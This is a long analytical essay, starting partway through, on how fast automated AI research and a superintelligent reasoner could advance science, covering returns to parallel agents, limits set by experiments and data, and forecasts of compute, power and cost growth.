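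The effect of AI taking over AI research depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling never matters and the standard prediction of an explosion holds. If it improves more slowly than inputs grow, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

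Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these will happen. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to use them, and he still expects automation to produce a technological explosion. But he objects that forecasters take data from a period when the ceiling rarely mattered and apply it to one when the number of researchers could grow far faster than ever before.

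### Faster answers or harder problems

Naam goes further, arguing that extra agents mostly make a group faster. He sees little sign that a large group can solve much harder problems than a small group with more time. In the experiments he relies on, the difficulty of the problems a group can solve grows logarithmically with the number of agents, or more slowly, so each tenfold increase in agents adds the same small amount or less.

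If returns to compute are logarithmic, improvements in AI software would not make further improvements come faster and faster. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many agents, but takes 10% more research than the doubling before it. Suppose also that research output is proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents. Starting from 1,000 agents, ten doublings give about a million agents and twice the output. But the next doubling takes 2.6 times as much research as the first, so it takes 30% longer. After twenty doublings, about a billion agents produce three times the original output, and the next doubling takes more than twice as long as the first.

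Naam also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments followed a power law in tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1. The comparison is rough, because the researchers may have used many of those tokens for work other than running experiments, and one better experiment can be worth several poor ones. From this and other figures, Naam tentatively calculates that the feedback loop in AI software is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

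He acknowledges that the data are thin and could change. He also leaves open whether large groups of agents can produce the new concepts he expects self-sustaining progress to need. Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much the argument matters, because the underlying models are still improving quickly with or without large groups of agents.

### Why others assume stronger returns

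Forecasters who predict an intelligence explosion use much larger values for the returns to research labour. As Naam describes it, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's illustrative model has twice as many researchers producing twice as many papers, a λ of 1. He contrasts this with the model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), where he says doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times faster, a λ of about 1.4. That is better than perfect parallel work, and at first sight it is hard to reconcile with Ord's 0.5 to 0.7.

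The optimistic numbers come from historical data rather than tests of AI agents. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, the returns to research effort, in three areas of AI research. Roughly, each past doubling of research effort went with 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of software efficiency. If AI did all the research, the same chips could run more AI researchers as software became more efficient, so progress would accelerate if r were above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it. They describe the uncertainty in r as substantial.

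In Ord's equation, r corresponds to λ/β. Historical data mainly let us estimate this ratio, so both sets of numbers could be right. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.4 gives an r of 1.5, and so does a λ of 1.5 with a β of 1. Progress accelerates in both cases, but much faster in the second. With AI doing the research and the amount of hardware fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β). By the time A has risen a thousandfold, its growth rate has risen about fourfold with the first pair of numbers and about 32-fold with the second. So if Ord's estimates for groups of agents are right, an explosion is still possible, but it would probably be slower.

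Chan and colleagues also point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. But researchers who were ten times slower would take ten times as long over all their thinking, including the serial parts, whereas having a tenth as many researchers would slow progress by a factor of about 3 if λ is 0.5, or about 5 if λ is 0.7.

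According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says an explosion is credible but probably won't happen, because progress might flatten out even after AI can do everything a human researcher does. His paper on the dynamics also proves that growth can't reach infinity in finite time if rounds of improvement have any minimum length, however much each round achieves. An old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff has no such minimum. In it, AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, then one year, then six months, and they reach infinite speed after four years. The limit matters less in practice than it might sound, because with a minimum of one month, computer speed would still double every month until something else stopped it.

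All these loops depend on the fact that a more efficient AI program lets the same chips run more researchers. Advances in most other sciences, such as a better theory of superconductors, don't do this. Chan and colleagues note that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required far more research labour over time. The values that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses for technology as a whole give a λ/β of only about 0.3. So AI research could accelerate sharply while much of the rest of science still gets the kind of front-loaded gains in the millionfold example.

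### Better researchers instead of more of them

A stronger reply to the sceptics is that their curves describe today's models, and a better model can have a different curve. If it raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from one in a million to one in a hundred, that helps as much as making 10,000 times as many attempts.

Ord points out that growth models like the one above treat a better AI as more copies of the same AI, so they describe an explosion in the amount of labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) partly fixes this by modelling separately how better technology gets more research out of each unit of compute and how it shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do. It still doesn't cover an AI that has ideas no human would have. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, gave the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit for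 the company's Navier–Stokes result and the model most of it.

A superintelligent reasoner might also be much better at managing its own copies. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's code and results without years of training. Copies now tend to share the same biases, but developers could give them different ways of thinking. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that developers would replace fixed roles for agents with training in teamwork, and Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now does some of this training.

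The gains from better coordination could be large. At a λ of 0.6, a million agents make about 4,000 times the progress of one. Raising λ to 0.8 would increase that to about 63,000 times. Matching that progress with λ at 0.6 would take a hundred times as many agents.

But coordination can't reduce serial depth, so λ can rise only as far as the work can be done in parallel. Trammell suggests measuring this directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that point shifts with better coordination tools. He says people have barely studied the question.

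## The case that observation and experiment set the pace

Better ideas and better teamwork speed up the part of research that happens inside computers. Some people argue that the rest of research matters more, because scientists mainly lack facts about the world, and faster thinking does not speed up the instruments and experiments that supply those facts.

In The Technium's *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone, which he calls "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because too many of the necessary measurements don't exist yet, and the experiments that would provide them take days, months or years. He thinks physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Faster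 simulations don't remove the problem, because somebody has to check a simulated cell against a real one, which grows at its usual pace.

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a researcher who gets extra working time in a place cut off from the outside world. The researcher can't bring a whole library or laboratory, and a project soon stalls because it needs one email or one order that may have to wait up to a year. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would face that problem constantly.

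### What a few frames of video contain

In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal challenged the boldest claim from the other side, the webcam and falling apple example in *That Alien Message*. He grants that the reasoner has somehow worked out how the file encodes a picture, and that no mathematics is too hard for it.

Two frames in which the apple turns slightly could be enough to infer solid objects in three dimensions. Markings near the middle of the red patch shift further than those near its edge. Some vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other, while nothing outside the patch changes. A flat image of a rotating ball would change in the same way.

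A third frame would let the reasoner calculate the apple's acceleration. If the apple's positions are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the change in its speed, measured in distance per frame, is x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁. At 30 frames a second, gravity makes this about 1.1 centimetres. In a picture one metre wide and 1,920 pixels across, that is about 21 pixels, which is easy to measure. The reasoner would know the acceleration only in pixels per frame squared, because it doesn't know the apple's size or the time between frames. With a fourth and fifth frame, it could check whether the acceleration is constant.

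After that, each frame adds very little, because a reasoner that expects constant acceleration can predict nearly everything in the next image. On average, a bit that it can predict with 99% confidence eliminates only 2% of the remaining probability, while an ideal bit eliminates half. So anyone could learn far less from a video than its file size suggests. titotal points out that an expensive camera is hardly better than a toy one in a completely dark room.

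### Why gravity is so hard to see

Under Newton's law of gravitation, any two masses attract each other with a force of Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a very small constant. A video of two apples falling side by side looks like evidence against this law, because they fall at the same rate and don't seem to move towards each other.

The apples do attract each other, but extremely weakly. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, titotal gets the force about right. But he gives almost the same number for the acceleration, which should be numerically ten times larger because each apple's mass is 0.1 kg. The error carries through to his other figures.

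| Two apples, starting at rest | titotal's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Force between them | 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons |
| Acceleration of each | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they meet | 5 days | about 30 hours |

His conclusion still holds by a wide margin. A movement of 1.3 nanometres is about 400,000 times smaller than one pixel of the webcam picture. If the apples floated undisturbed, each would take about an hour and three-quarters to move one pixel, but real apples hit the floor in under a second.

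The air is a bigger problem. Titotal estimates that a light breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is more than 7 billion times the attraction. If the difference between the breeze's push on one apple and on the other varied randomly by that much, the reasoner would need more than 5 × 10¹⁹ videos to get the average error down to the size of the attraction, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements. Even that might not work, because two apples side by side change the flow of air around them. The changed flow could push them together in every video, and averaging doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction.

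The reasoner could instead try to explain why the apples fall at all. With Newton's law, it has to suppose that an object outside the picture has about 6 × 10²⁵ times the mass of an apple and a centre more than 6,000 kilometres below. titotal lists explanations that need no such object. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or objects might simply accelerate downwards by nature.

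He may be a little too dismissive of Newton's law here. Any sensible reasoner would assume that the world continues beyond the edge of the picture, and once it had the idea that masses attract, a planet wouldn't be an outlandish guess. The r² isn't arbitrary either, because an influence that spreads out evenly from a point in three dimensions covers a sphere whose area grows as r², so its strength falls as 1/r². These are reasons to put Newton's law on the list, but the video contains no usable evidence that gravity weakens with distance. During a one-metre fall, the Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million, which shifts the apple by about 50 nanometres, or a ten-thousandth of a pixel.

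A falling apple provides even less evidence for general relativity, because the theory's predictions for it differ from Newton's by at most about one part in a billion. Physicists accepted general relativity because of evidence from astronomy. Astronomers learned from long and very precise observation that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. During a solar eclipse, they also photographed the bending of starlight that grazes the Sun, an angle of 1.75 arcseconds, or about one two-thousandth of a degree.

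Yudkowsky had suggested that a bent blade of grass might help. But how far a blade droops depends on its weight relative to its stiffness, so a blade twice as heavy and twice as stiff would droop the same way. A reasoner can work out the ratio from a photograph, but not the weight or the stiffness itself, and more compute can't change that. The data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, proves that no calculation on a set of data can increase the information it contains about the world, though calculation can make that information easier to use.

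titotal also admits to a trick. He had shown his readers a picture of an apple and one of grass and invited them to look for general relativity in them, but both pictures were computer graphics, and the software behind them used neither theory of gravity.

Measuring the gravitational attraction between ordinary objects takes a specially built device. In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish hung a bar with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, so that the Earth's pull on the two balls balanced and even a tiny sideways force would twist the wire. He then brought up lead balls of about 160 kg, each of which attracts an object 1,600 times as strongly as an apple would at the same distance. He moved them from one side of the small balls to the other and compared the twists, which cancelled out steady influences unrelated to the lead balls. An enclosure kept out draughts. Each part of the design removed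 or reduced something that would otherwise have hidden the force, and titotal argues that nobody records data like this by accident.

### Considering a theory and believing it

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the reasoner would have general relativity in mind as one of its theories, while titotal tests whether the reasoner would think it likely. On titotal's reading, the reasoner has to rank Newton's gravity near the top of its list after three frames, and give general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. He mentions the weaker reading, that the reasoner would only have the theory in mind, but sets it aside because typing at random would eventually produce the equations too.

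Bayes' rule shows what each version needs. For two theories A and B:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

Suppose A is general relativity and B is the rule that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate. Both fit the webcam frames equally well, so the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change, whether the reasoner sees three frames or three million. General relativity's place on the list depends entirely on how plausible the reasoner found it before looking. If general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than the simple rule, and each extra bit halves the starting probability, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely and stays that way.

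A reasoner that already knew how light and electromagnetism behave would, like Einstein, give general relativity much better odds from the start. But it would have to learn how they behave from a source other than three pictures of an apple.

For the weaker claim to hold, the reasoner needs enough compute to reach theories that long and a sense of simplicity that favours curved space. The stronger claim requires observations on which the theories disagree, and titotal is right that the webcam doesn't provide them. The weaker claim could still be true, and it isn't as empty as he suggests. A reasoner with both theories in mind could work out that it should look at Mercury, which random typing wouldn't reveal, though it would still need a telescope to make the observation.

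### What holds back a very intelligent researcher

titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more to work with than a few frames. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), considers an AI in that more realistic position. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, thinks 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and can direct laboratory equipment and human assistants.

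Amodei takes his main idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a bit more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes measuring the marginal returns to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He lists five things that could limit those returns.

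| Limiting factor | Amodei's examples | What intelligence could do about it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones | Find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, though some waiting may remain |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | Help build a bigger accelerator |
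| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, human metabolism | Invent tools that measure or change one part of a living system, but gain little on chaos |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, clinical trial rules, people's habits | Improve the trial system, or make human trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | The speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit | Nothing |

Amodei differs from Kelly in the last column. He agrees that these factors would severely limit a superintelligence at first, but expects it to gradually find ways around most of them. He envisions AI as a "virtual biologist" that chooses and directs experiments and invents new instruments, and he objects to treating it as a tool for analysing the data biologists already have.

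He guesses that this AI could make at least ten times as many major biological discoveries each year, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Biologists now make about one such discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Some discoveries also come long after they became possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

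These are good reasons to think that intelligence is scarce in biology, but they don't establish a factor of ten, which Amodei presents as a guess. CRISPR is easy to pick out in hindsight, and nobody has counted the equally promising findings about bacteria that led nowhere.

His guesses about faster progress show that he thinks the limit is how long experiments take. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. A thousand years in ten and a hundred in one are both hundredfold speed-ups, but ten years leave time for ten times as many successive experiments. Suppose a line of research needs 20 rounds of experiments, each designed from the results of the last and each taking three months. The research would take five years even if the thinking took no time. With more laboratories, the AI could pursue thousands of such lines at once,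 but none would finish sooner. To fit 20 rounds into one year, it would have to cut each to about 18 days.

Some clinical trials could be sped up much more than others. Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many. He points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which by his account took nine months to approve and could arguably have taken two. Trials of treatments for ageing are much harder to speed up. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan, but concedes that nobody may be able to tell within the 5 to 10 years he considers. To tell sooner, researchers would need an early biological sign that reliably predicts how long people will live, and they would have to confirm its reliability by waiting to see how long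 people lived.

### Getting more out of existing data

A superintelligent reasoner with access to the scientific literature could look up general relativity. It is harder to say how many undiscovered theories the existing record could support.

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?* argues that being confident in a theory often doesn't take much more evidence than noticing it in the first place. The arithmetic supports this. A reasoner that starts with a trillion equally likely theories needs about 40 bits of evidence to bring the right one to even odds, and another 10 bits to make it a thousand times more likely than all the others combined. About four-fifths of the evidence is therefore needed just to make the theory worth considering.

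Strata of the World suggests that researchers with good judgement seem to have absorbed more evidence than their colleagues. A researcher who is five bits of evidence ahead has a search space 32 times smaller and will make guesses that look strangely accurate. Nobody has come close to absorbing all the evidence that exists, so an AI that did might be far more than five bits ahead.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Einstein as its example. It took eight years to test general relativity on new data, at the solar eclipse of 1919, but the supplement argues that the wait didn't delay real progress. The theory already explained Mercury's orbit, though scientists gave this less credit because the data were older than the theory. That habit protects people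 from fooling themselves, but according to the supplement, a better reasoner wouldn't need it.

The eight years must run from 1911, since Einstein didn't finish the theory until 1915. His 1911 prediction for the bending of starlight was half the later one. He corrected it by completing the theory, before anyone had measured the bending, which strengthens the supplement's case for thinking. But he could check the finished theory against Mercury only because astronomers had already observed its orbit. Some theories will also fit old data by luck, so a reasoner that tests billions of them needs stronger safeguards against this than Einstein did.

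Unlike Einstein, the particle physicists in Amodei's example have theories that agree on everything anyone has measured, so existing data don't contain the extra 10 bits needed to choose between them. Biology has a similar problem despite its enormous databases. Amodei once collected data on the proteins in biological samples, and he says such data often don't show which cells a protein came from, which part of the cell it was in, or what stage of its life the cell had reached. A reasoner might recover some of this by comparing many studies. But if nobody recorded the stage and nothing else in the data depends on it, it can't be recovered from the data.

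### Fewer, faster and parallel experiments

Amdahl's law applies to waiting for experiments too. According to the supplement, thinking a thousand times faster doesn't mean inventing things a thousand times faster, but a clever reasoner would also look for ways to wait less. If waiting takes up 10% of a project, infinitely fast thought makes the project 10 times faster, and cutting the waiting to a tenth as well makes it 100 times faster.

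One way is to replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test gives the right answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of about 130 of them is right about 99% of the time. This works only if the tests' errors are independent. If the tests all use the same contaminated cells, they can all be wrong together.

Another is to run several experiments at once on the same sample and untangle the results by calculation, which makes sense when laboratory time is scarcer than computation. The reasoner could also make the experiment smaller. AISafety.info notes that molecular-scale experiments can be extremely fast because the distances are so short. The time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance, so it crosses a thousandth of a millimetre about a million times faster than a whole millimetre. Working at this scale could greatly speed up chemistry,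 but not experiments that depend on an animal's growth, since a mouse would still take weeks to mature.

A reasoner can also build something that works whichever theory is right. According to the supplement, engineers gave early GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This is practical when only a few theories are possible, though the builder may have little idea why the machine works.

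The best historical evidence in the supplement is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected to need 15 years and $3 billion, but the project finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment, so they must have worked at least five times as fast, on average, as they had before. Most of the gain came from better instruments, which took people 11 years to develop. A superintelligent reasoner might develop those instruments much sooner, but it would still have to build and test them.

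AISafety.info adds that a reasoner that can develop theory very quickly could map out many possible technologies and pursue whichever needed the fewest experiments. If it wanted cheap energy, for instance, it might choose a design based on well-understood physics over a better one that needed ten years of trials. It would have no such choice if asked whether a particular drug causes harm after 30 years of use.

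## How much more compute could be had, and when

Some increases of this size are already available. A researcher whose method runs on one server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips needs 8,000 such chips for a thousand times the compute. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Running the method on all of it would give the researcher about 190,000 times the original compute. For a method now used on a small scale, a thousandfold increase depends mostly on money and on whose work gets priority.

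A project that already fills the largest data centres has to wait for somebody to build more.

### What recent growth rates imply

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (90% interval: 4 to 6). The largest training run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Clusters have grown more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, with more chips and better chips contributing about equally.

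The two rates differ partly because performance is the number of operations per second, while the compute in a training run also depends on how long the run lasts, and runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Companies' clusters also grew faster than governments', and developers switched to less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster. With both changes included, the performance of the leading company systems grew about threefold a year. Multiplying 3 by 1.4 gives 4.2, which matches an estimate of the yearly growth in training compute from 2018 to 2024 that Pilz and colleagues cite.

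If compute grows g times a year, reaching F times today's amount takes log F / log g years.

| Growth rate | 10³ times | 10⁶ times | 10¹² times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year (largest training runs) | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 17 years |
| 2.5 times a year (leading clusters) | 7.5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| 1.49 times a year (AI chip performance per dollar) | 17 years | 35 years | 69 years |

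The last row uses Epoch AI's figure for chips since 2023. That row applies to a laboratory that spends the same amount every year and gets more compute only because chips improve.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if compute grows fivefold each year until 2030, training runs could be about 3,000 times larger than today's. A trillionfold increase would take 17 years at the same rate, nearly three times as long as the period on which the estimate is based.

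Nearly all of this growth comes from doing more calculations at once, so it does little for problems that need a long series of steps, each depending on the last. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). Chips at opposite ends of a building therefore can't exchange results every cycle, however many chips there are.

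### Power, chips and money

Pilz and colleagues also projected that, if the trends continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts (GW) of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought companies could probably get the chips and the money, but no industrial site has used that much power. Spreading a training run over several sites would reduce the power needed at each one.

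Power demand rises because performance grows faster than efficiency, which has improved by a factor of only 1.34 a year. The original Colossus used about 300 MW in March 2025. At these rates, a cluster with a thousand times its performance would arrive after seven and a half years. Efficiency would have improved about ninefold by then, so the cluster would need about 33 GW. A cluster with a million times the performance would need about 3,600 GW, roughly the world's average electricity use.

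So far, construction has outpaced the trend. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has grown 3.3-fold a year. But a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so many of the sites due by early 2028 are already known. The largest of these, Meta's Hyperion, should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is only about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2, so the record will grow more slowly unless another site is expanded faster than planned.

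Training compute has also grown because runs have become longer, but that lengthening will soon end. A developer gains little from a run longer than about nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6, and a thousandfold increase would take 5.4 years instead of 4.3.

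Money may be the hardest constraint. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and the cost of training is now growing 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. In June, its *AI data centers* reported that investment by five of the largest companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026.

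OpenAI and Anthropic have kept increasing their compute quickly, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year up to the end of 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Together the two companies had perhaps 15–20% of the operating total at the end of that year. If their compute kept growing that much faster than the total, they would have about 80% of it within five years, and after that they could grow little faster than the chip industry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive.

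Spending would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year for the whole industry's compute to quadruple each year, assuming the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. Spending that started at $1 trillion would exceed the world's present output in about five years. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. A superintelligent reasoner might do that, so these limits are less firm here than in an ordinary business forecast, though it would first have to build the factories and power stations.

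### What a national project could do

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the United States could achieve a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it concentrated its resources. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4.

Berg and Ho considered a project in which the government would pool private companies' AI chips and spend about $244 billion a year, the same share of national output as the Apollo programme at its peak. It would run the equivalent of 27 million H100s for 100 days, at 40% of their top speed. It would need 7.4 GW, which they thought gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply. They assumed ample political support and looked mainly at physical obstacles.

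They checked the total in two ways, getting 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP from the money and about 3 × 10²⁹ from the number of chips. The chip figure seems a little high. 27 million H100s running at 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, which is closer to the headline figure.

The industry has since raised far more money than the project would have spent, though that money is spread across the world and follows no government plan. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and at the growth rates above the total must have passed 27 million during 2026. But these chips are in many places, and most are in use for other work. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, 100 days on all of Colossus 2 would give about 10²⁸ FLOP, and 100 days on Hyperion about 2.5 × 10²⁸. Those are 20 and 50 times the Grok 4 figure, though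 companies may have done larger runs since Grok 4 without publishing details. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 would take about eight Hyperions working together, so somebody would still have to pool the chips.

Berg and Ho also warn that developers usually test a method at several intermediate sizes before a very large run. Each test has to finish before the next one begins, and a bigger budget doesn't remove that wait.

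### Waiting for the price to fall

An expensive method can also become practical because the same result gets cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives a median price for AI output of about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and less than $0.50 in early 2026. That is a roughly 60-fold fall in three years, but the models on sale also changed, and tokens from different models aren't worth the same.

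Researchers therefore try to hold quality constant, and their estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also cites Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of completing a given task has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Zhu's own index fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and didn't fall at all in the last six months of that period.

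| Estimate | What it follows | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing a given task | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a given benchmark score | 3 to 4.3 |
| Zhu | List price per token at equal capability, across the market | 13.5 |

Much of the difference arises because the faster estimates track the price of the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu's covers every model on sale, including ones few careful buyers would choose. A superintelligent reasoner would presumably look for the cheapest one. But Zhu found that the measured price decline was much slower under two of his three methods when he excluded benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data. If leaked answers make small models look better than they are, the faster estimates could be too optimistic as well.

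The cost per task can fall more slowly than the price per token, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. Zhu couldn't establish any quality-adjusted fall in the cost per task. His data are weak, since he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses and covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate.

Newer models can also need fewer tokens to get the same result. In an example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025. By December, a newer model needed only 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold rather than ninefold, but that is still a rate of about fivefold a year.

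### How much of the saving other methods share

AI gets cheaper mostly through better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that hardware makes a given score about 1.3 times cheaper each year and algorithms make it about 3 times cheaper. A fluid simulation benefits only from the hardware improvement, so at 1.3 times a year its cost takes about 26 years to fall a thousandfold, unless somebody improves the simulation method.

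For language models, one study cited there found that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but it describes the method as unreliable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the three multiples in this report would take 3, 6 and 12 years to reach.

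I would be wary of extending the algorithmic gains that far. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. A widely used estimate puts them at 22,000-fold over ten years, but for models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP they may have been about 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware. At the scale of 2023, one design change, from older networks to the transformer used in today's language models, accounts for 72% of the gain measured in orders of magnitude, and nobody can predict when another change that large will come.

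### Whether the newest abilities stay expensive

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord argues that falling prices hide a rising cost. He notes that over seven years the leading models grew about 4,000-fold in size and came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task.

Ord divided the cost of an agent's work on a task by the hours a person would need to do it. On METR's chart, a human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. The agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at each model's most economical task length, but far more near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, its limit, where it failed half the time. Ord cautions that he had few models to compare and that the prices for OpenAI's models may have been too high.

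Redwood Research interprets the newer evidence differently. It estimates that current leading models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks of the length at which the models succeed half the time, and it finds that this share hasn't grown as the models improved. On that view, bills have risen because the tasks are longer.

Epoch AI accepts that a new ability can be expensive but doubts it will stay expensive. If an AI could first do some complex job for $50,000, and the price fell tenfold each year, the job would cost $500 after two years. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, because very small models may never manage some tasks, and that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle.

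Epoch AI's argument is stronger than Ord's for work that AI can already do. Someone screening a million materials with an existing method can save a lot by waiting. But a reasoner that keeps moving to harder problems always pays the price of the newest ability, so Ord's concern still applies to the problems that matter most here.

Scarcity could also push prices up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first part of 2026. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running a leading model at the same time.

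### How far physics allows chips to improve

Everything so far is a forecast, which engineers and investors could beat or miss. Physics sets limits that no budget can change, but they are far beyond these forecasts.

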